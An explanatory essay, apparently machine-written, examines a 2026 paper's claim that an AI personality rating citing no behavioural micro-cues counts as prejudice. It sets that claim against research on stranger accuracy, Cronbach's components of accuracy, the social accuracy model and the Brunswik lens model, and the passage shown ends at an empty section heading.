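# Small Cues or Whole Impressions: How Accurate Judgements of Personality Are Made, and How to Tell Whether an AI's Rating Is a Perception or a Prejudice

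## The claim about small cues, and what it could mean

Personality judgement means deciding what someone is generally like, such as sociable, careless or prone to worry. People judge their friends this way, and also strangers, sometimes from only a face, a voice or a few seconds of watching. AI systems have begun to do the same. A multimodal large language model, which takes in pictures and often sound as well as text, can process a clip of a person talking and return personality scores. *Perception or Prejudice* (Kang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists interview screening, mental-health triage and companion robots among the uses that depend on this ability.

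In their May 2026 paper, Kang and colleagues also argue briefly that half a century of research shows that accurate judgements rest on "integrating specific behavioral micro-cues", such as shifts of gaze or posture, and not on "gestalt impressions", which are impressions of the whole. They then write, "By definition, a rating that cites no such cues is a prejudice". Using a quiz about the cues as their test, they found that 51% of the correct ratings from 27 models were not grounded in such cues.

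The first step reports a finding that evidence could overturn, whereas the second defines a word, which no experiment can overturn. There is also a gap between the steps, because what a judgement rests on can differ from what the judge cites for it. For example, a person who reads a stranger correctly from a glance may be unable to say afterwards that the judgement came from the glance.

Kang and colleagues cite three works for the finding. One is the psychologist David Funder's 1995 theory of accurate judgement. As Funder summarised it in *Accurate Personality Judgment* (2012), a judge gets a trait right when relevant behaviour is available and the judge detects it and uses it correctly. Another is Ambady and Rosenthal's *Thin Slices of Expressive Behavior as Predictors of Interpersonal Consequences* (1992), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) of experiments in which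 people judged others from short stretches of behaviour. It compared those judgements with outcomes such as whether a speaker was lying or how effective a teacher was, so it is a somewhat loose fit for a claim about personality traits.

The remaining reference, *Generalizing Gaze Estimation with Outlier-guided Collaborative Adaptation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021), is a computer vision paper. It describes software that estimates the direction of a person's gaze, as two angles, from an image of their face. Such software becomes less accurate when the people, cameras and lighting differ from those in the images it learned from. The paper's method recovers part of that loss, improving on the baseline system by between 11.8% and 36.9% in four tests of this sort. This is evidence that a machine can measure where somebody is looking, but it doesn't show whether looking away reveals anything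 about their character. The paper calls gaze an important indicator of attention, but attention at a given moment is not a trait. (The name Ruicong Liu is on both author lists, which may explain why the paper was cited.) The support for the claim therefore has to come from the theory and the meta-analysis.

### Traits, strangers and short recordings

*Accurate Personality Judgment* defines a personality trait as a pattern of thought, emotion and behaviour that stays relatively consistent over time and across situations. Murphy and Hall (2021), in *Capturing Behavior in Small Doses*, distinguish traits from states, which are temporary. A candidate who stammers through a job interview is in an anxious state. Calling her an anxious person implies that she would also be uneasy at work next month and at home on Sunday, which nobody can see in the interview. So a judge who rates any trait from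 a recording is guessing about behaviour outside it.

Psychologists usually sort traits under five broad headings, the Big Five. Openness covers curiosity, imagination and wide interests. Conscientiousness shows in turning up on time and finishing the job, for example, and extraversion shows in energy, talk and sociability. Agreeableness is roughly kindness and readiness to cooperate. Neuroticism is a tendency to anxiety, anger and low mood, and its opposite is emotional stability. The headings came from statistics. When many people describe themselves or others on long lists of items, the answers that go together fall into about five clusters. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of the dispositions of AI language models, describes the Big Five as the dominant scheme of its type in personality psychology and notes that the same five factors recur across questionnaires,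 observers and languages. Kang and colleagues also use the Big Five, and have a model choose one of five levels, from very low to very high, for each trait.

A judge who has never met the person being judged is at zero acquaintance. Funder's textbook chapter *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment* (W. W. Norton) describes an early study in which undergraduates sat together in small groups for fifteen minutes without talking and then rated one another. Other researchers have given judges still photographs, recorded voices or video clips.

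The term "thin slice" describes the material being judged, not the judge. Ambady and Rosenthal introduced it for observations of behaviour lasting no more than five minutes. They admitted to choosing this limit "rather arbitrarily", with an older study in mind that had shown how much happens in five minutes of a therapeutic interview. The limit applied to everything a judge saw of the same person, so their review would have excluded a study that used sixty ten-second clips, or ten minutes in total. Murphy and Hall report that the field still has no fixed definition, although slices typically run under five minutes. They add that a slice is, strictly, an excerpt from something longer, so a brief encounter that is recorded and used in full doesn't count. Much of the appeal of slices is practical, because coding full interactions takes so long. In one project that Murphy and Hall mention, two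 coders timed how long doctors looked at their patients throughout some 2,000 consultations, which averaged about ten minutes each.

*Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings* points out that researchers often use "zero acquaintance", "thin slice" and "first impression" interchangeably, but a judgement can fit one of these terms without fitting another. The silent undergraduates were judging at zero acquaintance, but they had observed each other for three times the maximum length of a thin slice. A mother who watches ten seconds of her son on film sees a thin slice of somebody she has known all his life, and if she describes him well, it is mostly because she already knew him. The clips that Kang and colleagues use meet both conditions, because each shows fifteen seconds of one person speaking and the personality scores come from a crowd of online raters.

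### Three things that "gestalt" can mean

A whole impression is a judgement of the person as a whole that the judge makes without listing cues. Psychologists also call it a gestalt, molar or holistic impression. They have used these names for at least three different things, and whether Kang and colleagues are right depends a good deal on which one they mean.

Sometimes "global" describes the form of the answer. A coder watching a clip can count the smiles or give the person a single score for awkwardness. Murphy and Hall classify awkwardness and dominance as molar constructs, which are more abstract and holistic. They classify the number of smiles and the time spent gazing as micro behaviours, which a coder can record with little or no interpretation. A global rating doesn't show how the coder arrived at it. She may have tallied cues in her head before writing down a 6. Every Big Five score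 is global in this sense, including the scores that Kang and colleagues ask of their models, so Kang and colleagues can hardly mean that an accurate rating is never global in this sense.

"Gestalt" can also describe how a judge combines cues. Suppose that a judge's rating *R* of somebody's warmth depends on smiling (*S*) and on looking at the other person (*G*). If the judge simply adds the cues up, then

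*R* = *a* + *bS* + *cG*

and one more smile always raises the rating by *b*, whatever the eyes are doing. A configural judge, for whom each cue changes the meaning of the others, needs at least one further term:

*R* = *a* + *bS* + *cG* + *dSG*

Now one more smile is worth *b* + *dG*, so its effect may be large when the person is looking at somebody and zero when the person is staring at the floor. Funder's chapter for W. W. Norton describes "configural aspects of the face" from which people can learn something about personality, but which are difficult, perhaps impossible, to specify exactly.

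A configural judgement is still made entirely from cues, but no cue has a fixed value. Integrating cues in this way is one meaning of "gestalt", so it is awkward to contrast "integrating" cues with having a gestalt impression. One of Kang and colleagues' worked examples seems to be configural. A man leans in, widens his eyes and raises his eyebrows within about three seconds. In the answer key, the movements together count as a gesture that builds rapport, and therefore as a sign of high agreeableness. If he had raised his eyebrows while leaning away, a viewer might have taken him to be doubtful or alarmed.

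Finally, a gestalt can be an impression that a judge forms from a person's group or looks, before the person has done anything. Ambady and Rosenthal cite research by Berry and McArthur in which people perceived baby-faced adults as more honest, naive, warm and kind than adults with mature faces. In Funder's account, judges' first impressions of a person agree because the judges share superficial stereotypes of this sort, and the impressions can agree even when they are largely wrong. This kind of impression is much closer to what people ordinarily call prejudice. It need not be holistic, though, because it can rest on a single feature, such as a round face or a foreign accent.

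Measuring smiles shows how these meanings differ. In *How Long?*, Murphy, Ruben and colleagues (2025) had coders measure smiling in clips of two or three minutes. Some coders counted the smiles, some timed them, and others gave a score from 1 to 9 for their overall impression of how much the person smiled. That score is a gestalt in form, since the coder lists nothing. It is not a configural judgement of the person, because it concerns only one behaviour, and it does not come from the person's group or looks, at least if the coder is doing the job properly. In the one dataset with both scores and counts, which covered 97 people on video calls, the two correlated at .85, where 1 would be a perfect match, so the overall score did not lose much information here.

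The same holds for trait ratings. In *Personality judgments from everyday images of faces*, people rated photographs on the Big Five, and smiling seemed to separate the faces they rated high from those they rated low on every trait except conscientiousness. The raters gave global scores, but on the other four traits a single visible cue could account for part of the difference between high and low scores.

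Smiling is also a problem for the definition of prejudice. Kang and colleagues use the inference from a smiling face to high agreeableness as their example of a superficial correlation, which lets a model guess right without understanding. Yet a model that wrote "high agreeableness, because she smiles at the fourth second" would have cited a specific piece of behaviour, so its rating would not count as prejudice under the literal definition. Presumably they would reply that whether a smile is good evidence depends on when it comes and what the person is saying. That is a reasonable reply, but it brings back the configural kind of gestalt, in which a cue's value depends on the things around it.

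On a charitable reading, they object to impressions based on looks or group membership, or on a single feature considered out of context. A global, configural rating could avoid both faults.

### Micro-cues and micro-expressions

A micro-cue is a single small observable event, such as a glance away, a nod or a shift of posture. Kang and colleagues use the word without defining it. Their closest term is "atomic observation", which means the smallest indivisible behavioural event, such as a single eyebrow raise or a brief pause. The AI model that drafts these observations is instructed to record what is observable and never to explain it. This is a sensible requirement for any micro-cue. An observer should be able to find the event in the recording and describe it without mentioning a trait, as in "looks down and to the left while speaking" rather than "seems withdrawn".

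It is less clear how small a micro-cue has to be. In the example of the man leaning in, the answer key lists the lean, the widened eyes and the raised brows together as the strongest "single cue" for high agreeableness in the clip, though if an eyebrow raise counts as one cue, these are three. Some of Murphy and Hall's micro behaviours, such as total speaking time, are sums over a whole recording. A count of smiles is made up of micro-cues, but it doesn't happen at a particular moment. If a micro-cue can be as large as a whole gesture, the contrast between small cues and whole impressions becomes a matter of degree.

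A micro-cue is also different from a micro-expression, the psychologist Paul Ekman's term for a facial movement that lasts a fraction of a second. Micro-expressions are associated with the idea that people's true feelings sometimes "leak" out through behaviour they control poorly. Ambady and Rosenthal trace this idea to a 1969 paper by Ekman and Wallace Friesen. A micro-cue need not be facial or brief. For example, somebody can shift posture and stay that way for a minute. A micro-cue also doesn't imply that the person is hiding anything. Ekman and Friesen's account concerns feelings, which are states, so a judge who catches a micro-expression still has to infer a trait from the feeling.

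Kang and colleagues sometimes blur this distinction. In one question, they ask when a notable "micro-expression" relevant to the man's agreeableness occurs, and offer six 1.2-second intervals as answers. The correct interval contains the same widened eyes and raised brows as before. A micro-expression in Ekman's sense could fit in that interval, but the question doesn't require the movement to be that brief, and raising one's eyebrows to make a point is an ordinary expression that anyone in the room could see.

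### The questions inside the claim

Once the terms are separated, the claim becomes four questions, and a yes to one does not guarantee a yes to the next.

One question is whether small cues carry the information. If people who often look away are just as extraverted as people who hold a gaze, no judge can learn anything about extraversion from looking away, however carefully the judge watches.

Judges don't necessarily use the cues that are informative. They can all overlook an informative cue or rely on a worthless one. They can also be accurate for reasons a researcher has missed. Murphy and Hall mention studies in which people judged accurately, but none of the behaviours the researcher chose to measure could explain their accuracy.

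Ambady and Rosenthal thought that people convey their expectations and biases through cues so subtle that people send and receive them unconsciously. If so, a judge can rely on a cue without singling it out, and the judgement would feel to the judge like a whole impression.

Kang and colleagues' definition already requires judges to cite micro-cues, so it fails to distinguish two judges who differ in an important way. One has responded to the stranger's behaviour but cannot put it into words. The other has gone by the stranger's face or accent. Neither cites a micro-cue, so both count as prejudiced. A third judge, who goes by the accent but afterwards mentions a glance that did occur, does not count as prejudiced.

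## Choosing what an accurate rating must match

Researchers can't directly measure how extraverted a stranger really is, so they call a rating accurate when it matches some other measure of the person, known as the criterion. Every criterion is imperfect too. Some psychologists concluded that nobody can settle whether a personality judgement is right, because any check only compares one person's opinion with another's. Funder, in his chapter for W. W. Norton, takes a more practical view and treats a judgement like a personality test, which researchers validate by checking whether several kinds of evidence agree. If a student's parents and friends call her conscientious, and she arrives on time for nearly every class over three semesters, a stranger who also called her conscientious was very probably right.

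### Self-reports, friends, behaviour and outcomes

Researchers often check a rating's accuracy against the person's own answers to a questionnaire. People have been present in every situation of their lives, and only they have direct access to their worries and daydreams. But they also like to look good, and they can deceive themselves. Connelly and Ones (2010), in *An Other Perspective on Personality*, pooled 263 samples of personality ratings made by other people and compared some of those ratings with academic achievement. A single outsider's rating of conscientiousness correlated at .41 with achievement, compared with .25 and .18 for self-ratings in two earlier reviews. For openness, self-ratings did somewhat better. So when a judge disagrees with a self-report, the judge isn't necessarily wrong.

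Deliberate faking may be a small part of the problem. Connelly and Ones describe a study in which McCrae and colleagues interviewed couples about questions where one partner's self-report differed from the other's description. Usually the two had understood the question differently or thought of different occasions, and almost nobody mentioned faking.

Friends and relatives have seen the person over a long time and in many settings, although closeness seems to matter more than hours spent together. Connelly and Ones found that spouses agreed with self-reports better than parents did. On openness, ratings correlated with self-reports at .45 for roommates, but at .12 for people who merely shared a house or dormitory. But the person usually chooses which friend fills in the form, and such friends tend to be generous and to see the person much as the person does. Averaging a friend's report with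 a self-report is better than using either alone, but it doesn't remove a bias that both share.

Observed behaviour is closer to what the word "trait" means. A researcher can record how often somebody starts a conversation and doesn't have to ask anyone's opinion of their character. However, the researcher needs recordings from many situations, and somebody still has to decide which trait each behaviour shows. Arriving early might show conscientiousness or anxiety about being late.

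Later outcomes, such as grades or performance at work, matter in practice, but they have many causes besides personality, and a rating can predict an outcome by measuring the wrong trait. In Connelly and Ones's data, other people's ratings of extraversion correlated at .35 with academic achievement, although self-rated extraversion had almost no relation to it. The correlations were highest for ratings by school principals, referees and interviewers. Ratings by friends and classmates correlated much more weakly, and sometimes negatively. Connelly and Ones suspect that the principals and interviewers partly mistook diligence for extraversion. If so, their ratings helped predict grades but were wrong about who was extraverted.

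### What agreement among strangers measures

The easiest criterion to obtain is the average rating given by other strangers. A researcher shows a clip to a group of people and treats their average rating as the correct answer. Agreement among the raters is called consensus. Accuracy requires some consensus, because judges who give conflicting ratings can't all be right, but judges can also agree on a mistake.

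Kenny (2021) sets out a model, PERSON, that puts numbers on this. In the model, a judge who hasn't yet seen the person do anything relies on appearance. The impression has a part *S*, which other judges share because they hold the same stereotypes about looks, and a part *R*, which is peculiar to this judge. Kenny sets the variance of *S* at 4 and that of *R* at 16, so the expected correlation between two judges is

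*S* / (*S* + *R*) = 4 / 20 = .20

The formula does not include the person's actual personality. The impression can reflect personality only if the stereotypes contain some truth, and Kenny estimates the correlation between personality and *S* at .36. One stranger's impression should therefore correlate with personality at .36 × √.20, or about .16.

Suppose a researcher averages the ratings of twenty strangers. The strangers' individual quirks mostly cancel out, and the reliability of the average rises to .83, which most researchers would consider good. Its correlation with personality rises only to .33, and adding more judges could never raise it above .36. The exact figures depend on the values Kenny chose, but the existence of a ceiling doesn't, because averaging removes only the errors that judges don't share.

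As judges see more of a person, they gradually rely on behaviour instead of looks. In Kenny's model, consensus rises from .20 towards .40, mostly in the first few dozen acts. An experiment by Blackman and Funder, which Funder describes in the W. W. Norton chapter, fits the idea that consensus and accuracy need not rise together. Judges watched between 5 and 30 minutes of a person in conversation. With more viewing time, their agreement with one another barely changed, from .24 to .26, while their agreement with the person's self-description rose from .21 to .27, a small but statistically significant gain.

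Apparent personality is the personality that strangers attribute to someone, rightly or wrongly. Actual personality is what the person is like across time and situations, and self-reports, friends' reports and records of behaviour are all attempts to measure it. Apparent personality is worth predicting in its own right, since impressions affect whom people hire, date or avoid. The crowd scores attached to Kang and colleagues' clips measure apparent rather than actual personality.

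### Cronbach's objection to a single score

A judge can match even a perfect criterion for uninteresting reasons. In *Accuracy*, a chapter on the components of social judgement, a man named Roberto correctly predicts that tomorrow will be warm and sunny. He may be optimistic about everything, or just about the weather, or he may have used good meteorology. We can't tell which from one correct prediction.

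The psychologist Lee Cronbach worked out the equivalent for judgements of people. In the studies he examined, a judge filled in a questionnaire as he thought another person had, and researchers took the size of his errors as a measure of empathy or social sensitivity. Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, a report that became a famous article the following year, used algebra to split those errors into four parts. Let *x* stand for people's own answers and *y* for the judge's predictions, with *N* people (*o*) and *k* items (*i*). A bar marks an average, and a prime marks what is left of an answer after removing the averages for the person and the item. The judge's squared error, added up over items and averaged over people, is the sum of these components:

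| Component | Formula | What makes it small |
|---|---|---|
| Elevation | *k*(ȳ − x̄)² | Using the same part of the scale as people do themselves |
| Differential elevation | (*k*/*N*) Σₒ[(ȳₒ − ȳ) − (x̄ₒ − x̄)]² | Knowing who gives high answers overall |
| Stereotype accuracy | Σᵢ[(ȳᵢ − ȳ) − (x̄ᵢ − x̄)]² | Knowing how people in general answer each item |
| Differential accuracy | (1/*N*) ΣₒΣᵢ(y′ₒᵢ − x′ₒᵢ)² | Knowing what is particular to each person |

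"Stereotype" here means only the average answer in the group. A judge could do well on elevation and stereotype accuracy without having met any of the people, so a single score mixes how the judge uses the scale, what the judge knows about people in general and what the judge knows about this person. Cronbach illustrated the problem with eight applicants for interviewing jobs, who interviewed one another and then predicted one another's answers. On average, their predictions of which items would get high answers correlated with the truth at about .7, but they were generally poor at telling individuals apart. Cronbach noted that eight people are too few to generalise from.

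The algebra also has an awkward consequence for judges with a little insight. Suppose that people's true scores on a trait have a standard deviation of 1, that the judge gets the average right, and that the judge's ratings have a standard deviation of *s* and correlate at *r* with the truth. The mean squared error is then

1 + *s*² − 2*rs*

A judge whose ratings correlate at .40 with the truth has an error of 1.20 if she spreads them as widely as people really differ (*s* = 1). A judge who knows nothing about the individuals and rates everyone as average has an error of only 1.00. The first judge does best if she narrows the spread of her ratings to *s* = *r* = .40, which reduces her error to .84. Cronbach concluded that somebody with weak evidence should treat people as if they were nearly alike, and he criticised teacher training that urged teachers to adapt to every pupil's unique pattern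 whether or not they could judge it.

Research on accuracy then slowed, in Funder's dating, from around 1955 to the mid-1980s. Cronbach's critique played a large part, because it made the earlier scores so hard to interpret. Psychologists also doubted that they could find a criterion at all, and their search for people who are good judges of everyone had disappointed them. Many social psychologists began studying how people form impressions instead of whether those impressions are right. Cronbach had recommended the less drastic step of measuring the components separately.

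### Normative and distinctive accuracy

A common way to do that now is the social accuracy model, which the psychologist Jeremy Biesanz introduced in 2010. It predicts judge *i*'s rating of person *j* on item *k* from two things, the person's criterion score *T* and the average person's score *N* on that item:

*Rating*ᵢⱼₖ = *b*₀ᵢⱼ + *b*₁ᵢⱼ*T*ⱼₖ + *b*₂ᵢⱼ*N*ₖ + error

The coefficient *b*₁ measures distinctive accuracy. It is the amount by which the rating rises when this person's score is one point higher and the average person's score stays the same. The coefficient *b*₂ measures normative accuracy, or how closely the ratings follow the average person. Both can vary with the judge and with the person judged. In the case of distinctive accuracy,

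*b*₁ᵢⱼ = *g* + *u*ᵢ + *v*ⱼ

where *g* is the overall average, *u* is high for a perceptive judge and *v* is high for somebody who is easy to read.

To see why the separation matters, imagine a lazy judge who knows the average profile and gives it to everyone. The criterion scores of three invented people, on a scale from 1 to 7, might look like this:

| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Correlation with the judge's profile |
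|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's rating of everyone | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 3 | |
| Ana | 4 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 3 | .77 |
| Ben | 6 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 | .62 |
| Cara | 5 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 2 | .94 |

The correlations average .78, even though the judge may never have looked at Ana, Ben or Cara. Most people are more agreeable than neurotic, so a profile with high agreeableness and low neuroticism fits nearly anybody. An average that high would be extraordinary if it reflected insight into the three people, but the judge cannot say which of them is the most extraverted. In the social accuracy model, this judge's ratings equal *N* exactly, so *b*₂ is 1 and *b*₁ is 0. A judge who moved each rating halfway from the average towards the person's own score would have a *b*₁ of .5.

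Normative accuracy is still a kind of knowledge, since a judge who knows what the average person is like will be right about most people most of the time. However, the average profile is also flattering, so a judge can score well on normative accuracy by describing everybody favourably. Funder mentions a study in which women judged personality more accurately than men overall, but only because they had a better idea of the average person.

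The two kinds of accuracy can also move in opposite directions. *The Cost of Forming More Accurate Impressions* (Biesanz and Human, 2010) starts from a model which predicts that a judge who is trying to be accurate will match the person's unique characteristics more closely and the average person's less closely. A single score that combines the two might not change, because the gain and the loss could cancel out.

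### How accurate strangers are, trait by trait

Connelly and Ones used only correlations across people, one trait at a time, and left out profile correlations, so the lazy judge would get no credit under their method. They also adjusted the results to estimate what a single rater would have achieved. The table gives their average correlations before any correction for unreliable measurement.

| Trait | Two strangers with each other | Stranger with self-report | Friend with self-report | Family member with self-report |
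|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .40 | .22 | .40 | .48 |
| Conscientiousness | .28 | .13 | .38 | .42 |
| Openness | .30 | .12 | .37 | .43 |
| Agreeableness | .27 | .09 | .29 | .37 |
| Neuroticism (scored as emotional stability) | .23 | .08 | .33 | .43 |

A correlation of .22 is modest. If half of the people are high in extraversion and the judge puts half of them in the high group, the judge will place about 61 people in 100 correctly, compared with 50 by guessing. For neuroticism, the figure is 54.

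Strangers' ratings of a person's extraversion, the easiest trait to judge, correlate .40 with one another but only .22 with the person's self-report. If strangers' impressions had only the true trait in common, and self-reports measured it perfectly, a correlation of .40 between two strangers would imply a correlation of √.40, or .63, between one stranger and the self-report. Faulty self-reports can't be the main reason for the shortfall, because friends' ratings correlate .40 with the same kind of self-report. Much of what strangers' impressions share must therefore be something other than the person's extraversion as the person or their friends would describe it.

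Larger panels help only up to a point. Connelly and Ones estimated how closely strangers' ratings would match self-reports if the strangers' errors cancelled out completely and self-reports didn't fluctuate over time. Their estimates were .43 for extraversion, .34 for conscientiousness, .31 for openness, .23 for agreeableness and .22 for emotional stability. For friends, the estimates ranged from .60 to .76. Strangers agreed with one another about extraversion more when they had both sound and picture (.48) than when they had only visual material (.30), but the type of material made little difference to how closely their ratings matched self-reports.

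The order of the traits makes sense, because extraverts talk and move about where anyone can see them, whereas worry is mostly private. Agreeableness is hard even for friends to judge. Connelly and Ones suggest this is because raters partly report how much they like the person, which differs from one rater to the next.

Krzyzaniak and colleagues (2019) tested whether watching people for a few more minutes makes personality judgements more accurate. They randomly assigned 431 online judges to watch clips of the same eight people lasting 30 seconds, one minute, three minutes or five minutes. They compared the judgements with an average of each person's self-report and reports from one or two acquaintances. With all traits combined, normative and distinctive accuracy were both above chance at every length, and neither rose reliably as the clips got longer.

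Judges showed distinctive accuracy for extraversion and agreeableness. Their ratings of conscientiousness and neuroticism followed the average person, and the analysis detected no distinctive accuracy for these traits. Their ratings of openness showed neither kind of accuracy. Distinctive accuracy improved with time only for extraversion, and it fell slightly for openness. These results concern the pattern of answers within one trait, such as whether somebody is more talkative than energetic, so they cannot be compared directly with the correlations in the table.

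They also conflict with an earlier study by Carney and colleagues, agreeing with it about little except extraversion. According to Funder's summary, judges in that study could rate extraversion and conscientiousness with some accuracy after five seconds but needed several minutes for agreeableness, openness and neuroticism.

Only eight people were judged, which is a small number for drawing conclusions about traits. Funder describes an analysis by Human and Biesanz in which accuracy varied far more between the people judged than between the judges (standard deviations of .20 and .04). Krzyzaniak and colleagues found that it varied about equally, but in either case a different eight people could have given different results. The judges may also have got bored, since those in the five-minute group watched forty minutes of video for fifty cents, and accuracy appeared to dip between three and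 five minutes.

### How much age and sex explain

A judge can achieve some distinctive accuracy without noticing anything that the people being rated did, because the model compares each person with the average for everyone, not with the average for people of the same age and sex. For example, if the women in a sample are somewhat more agreeable than the men, a judge who rates every woman as slightly more agreeable than every man will gain some distinctive accuracy.

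Borkenau, Mauer and colleagues (2004), in *Thin slices of behavior as cues of personality and intelligence*, examined how much such stereotypes matter. They filmed 600 people in 15 short episodes. In one, the person had to define a made-up word and argue for the definition. Judges rated the people from the films, and the researchers also collected self-reports, reports from people who knew them, and intelligence tests. The judges' shared stereotypes about age and sex turned out to be mostly accurate, but they contributed little to the agreement among judges. A shared belief that hardly moves the ratings can't account for much of their accuracy either. (Whether it would still be a prejudice to rely on an accurate stereotype is a separate matter.)

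This doesn't contradict Kenny's model, in which strangers who have seen no behaviour agree only because of stereotypes. The judges in this study had some behaviour to base their ratings on. The finding also doesn't rule out the influence of stereotypes about aspects of appearance other than age and sex, such as a baby face or an expensive jacket.

There was also evidence beyond consensus that the ratings were accurate. They correlated with reports from people who knew the person, and the correlation grew stronger as the researchers added episodes, though adding more than six made little difference. Impressions of the same person in different episodes correlated at only .43 on average, which helps to explain why a single episode is a weak basis for judging a trait. Ratings of intelligence strongly predicted scores on the intelligence tests, which don't depend on anyone's opinion of the person.

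Judges disagreed mainly because they had seen different episodes and interpreted what they saw differently. Someone who defends a silly definition for a full minute may strike one viewer as confident and another as stubborn.

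## Tracing a judgement to its cues

A researcher can't tell from accuracy alone why two judges rated the same person differently. One may have gone by how much the person talked, and the other by the person's shoes. Researchers usually find out with the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed in the mid-twentieth century. Brunswik held that people infer traits from cues, such as a smile or a loud voice, rather than perceiving the traits directly. Each cue is only loosely connected with a trait, so even a careful judge will sometimes be wrong.

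### The lens model, step by step

Suppose a researcher has clips of a hundred job interviews and wants to know how strangers judge extraversion. She starts by coding the cues. Assistants who don't know the candidates' personality scores watch each clip and record, for example, how long the candidate talks and how often they smile. Two assistants should code the same clips, because a cue that they can't record consistently won't correlate strongly with anything.

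She then correlates each cue with the criterion, perhaps an average of self-reports and friends' reports. This correlation is the cue's validity. Separately, she correlates each cue with the strangers' ratings, which gives its use. Finally, she puts the two sets of correlations side by side. With invented numbers, they might look like this:

| Cue | Validity (correlation with the criterion) | Use (correlation with the ratings) |
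|---|---|---|
| Time spent talking | .35 | .40 |
| Smiling | .15 | .35 |
| Looking away | −.02 | −.30 |
| Fashionable clothes | .20 | .03 |

These strangers give roughly the right weight to talking but too much to smiling. They take people who look away to be introverted, although looking away is almost unrelated to extraversion in these clips. They also overlook clothes, which would have helped them a little.

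*Consistency in personality trait judgments across online chatting and offline conversation* (2023) followed these steps with real people, correlating the average score on each cue first with the average rating of each trait and then with self-reports. Judges relied on many cues for extraversion in online chats and in offline conversation. They relied on many more cues for agreeableness and conscientiousness in conversation than online, and on few cues for neuroticism in either setting.

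Calling a correlation between a cue and a judgement "use" of the cue is slightly misleading. People who smile a lot may also nod a lot, so a judge who responds only to the nods will appear to use the smiles too. To find out which cue the judge responds to, a researcher has to vary one and hold the rest constant. For *Fidgeting and first impressions* (2026), Chertoff and Mesler ran an experiment in which they randomly assigned 388 people to short videos. They noted that few earlier studies had looked at how observers interpret fidgeting, although it is very common.

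### The lens model equation

The correlations in the table can't simply be added up, because cues overlap. Researchers therefore use multiple regression, which finds the weighted sum of the cues that best predicts a given outcome. They run it once to predict the criterion and once to predict the judge's ratings, using the same cues *X*₁ to *X*ₖ:

*Criterion* = *b*₁*X*₁ + … + *b*ₖ*X*ₖ + leftover

*Rating* = *c*₁*X*₁ + … + *c*ₖ*X*ₖ + leftover

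The lens model equation then breaks down the judge's accuracy:

*r* = *G* · *R*e · *R*s + *C* · √(1 − *R*e²) · √(1 − *R*s²)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *r* | Accuracy: the correlation between the ratings and the criterion |
| *R*e | How well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the criterion (*e* stands for the environment) |
| *R*s | How well a weighted sum of the cues predicts this judge's ratings (*s* stands for the subject, meaning the judge) |
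| *G* | The correlation between the two weighted sums, or how closely the judge's weights match the right ones |
| *C* | The correlation between the two leftovers |

The equation follows from the way regression works and is not a theory of how people think. Suppose the criterion and the ratings are each rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1. The part of the criterion that the cues predict then has a standard deviation of *R*e, and the leftover has one of √(1 − *R*e²). The ratings divide in the same way, with *R*s in place of *R*e. Because neither leftover correlates with any of the cues, the correlation between the ratings and the criterion has only two sources. The correlation between their predicted parts contributes *G* · *R*e · *R*s, and the correlation between their leftovers contributes the rest.

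For a judge with *R*e = .50, *R*s = .70, *G* = .80 and *C* = .10, the predicted parts contribute .80 × .50 × .70 = .28. The leftovers contribute .10 × √.75 × √.51, or about .06. The judge's accuracy is therefore about .34.

That is a realistic figure. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) lists an experiment in which three groups of students judged people's intelligence from recordings, with accuracies between .22 and .38. In another, students watched videotaped debates and judged the rapport between the speakers, with accuracies of .19 and .28. Three pathologists did worse when they rated the severity of cancer from 193 biopsy slides. Their ratings had a correlation of −.001 with how long the patients survived.

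The equation also helps show what limits a judge's accuracy. In the worked example, *R*e is only .50, so even perfect weights applied with perfect consistency would give an accuracy of .50 from the coded cues. If the judge applied her present weights in the same way every time, *R*s would be 1, the second term would be zero, and her accuracy would be .80 × .50 = .40. A formula that used her weights would therefore be more accurate than she is, because the gain from consistency would outweigh the loss of whatever she knew beyond the weighted sum.

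### Cues in combination

*C* matters most to the dispute about whole impressions. A weighted sum misses any configural pattern, such as eye contact that signals warmth only in somebody who is also smiling. But if the pattern is real and the judge picks up on it, people who are warmer than the sum predicts will also get higher ratings than the sum predicts, so the two leftovers will correlate and *C* will be above zero.

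The largest source of evidence on *C* is a meta-analysis by Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth. Its published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 judgement tasks from 86 papers. The working paper, Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, covers a slightly different set of 259 tasks from 78 papers and reports these averages:

| | Average across tasks |
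|---|---|
| Accuracy (*r*) | .55 |
| Predictability of the criterion (*R*e) | .79 |
| Predictability of the judge (*R*s) | .80 |
| Matching of weights (*G*) | .81 |
| Correlation of leftovers (*C*) | .05 |

An average *C* of .05 is tiny. Kaufmann and colleagues cite an average of .08 from earlier research and left the term out of their own analysis because it was so small. As in the worked example, a formula that imitated the judges would have been more accurate than the judges themselves, averaging .64 compared with .55. If the judges' feel for combinations of cues had added much accuracy, replacing them with a weighted sum should have made the judgements less accurate.

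However, most of these tasks were quite unlike watching a stranger. About four in five were laboratory studies, and many gave judges the values of two or three cues, which the experimenters had often made up. Where a paper didn't report *C*, Karelaia and Hogarth assumed it was zero, which is reasonable for artificial data but lowers the average. In tasks where the judges had to find or infer the cues themselves, the average *C* was .13, compared with .03 where the experimenters supplied them. Experts also had a higher *C* (.17) than novices (.03).

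How much a given *C* adds to accuracy also depends on *R*e and *R*s. A *C* of .13 adds about .05 with the average values from the meta-analysis, and .08 with the lower values in the worked example. The less the coded cues explain, the more a given *C* adds, and coded cues generally explain rather little about a stranger's personality.

A positive *C* doesn't prove that anyone is combining cues in a special way either, because the judge may have noticed something the researcher didn't code. If extraverts in the interview clips tell more jokes, and the judge likes jokes, both leftovers will include the effect of the jokes. Karelaia and Hogarth accept both explanations but think uncoded information is the likelier reason for the higher *C* in tasks where judges had to find their own cues.

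### Why a good linear fit proves little

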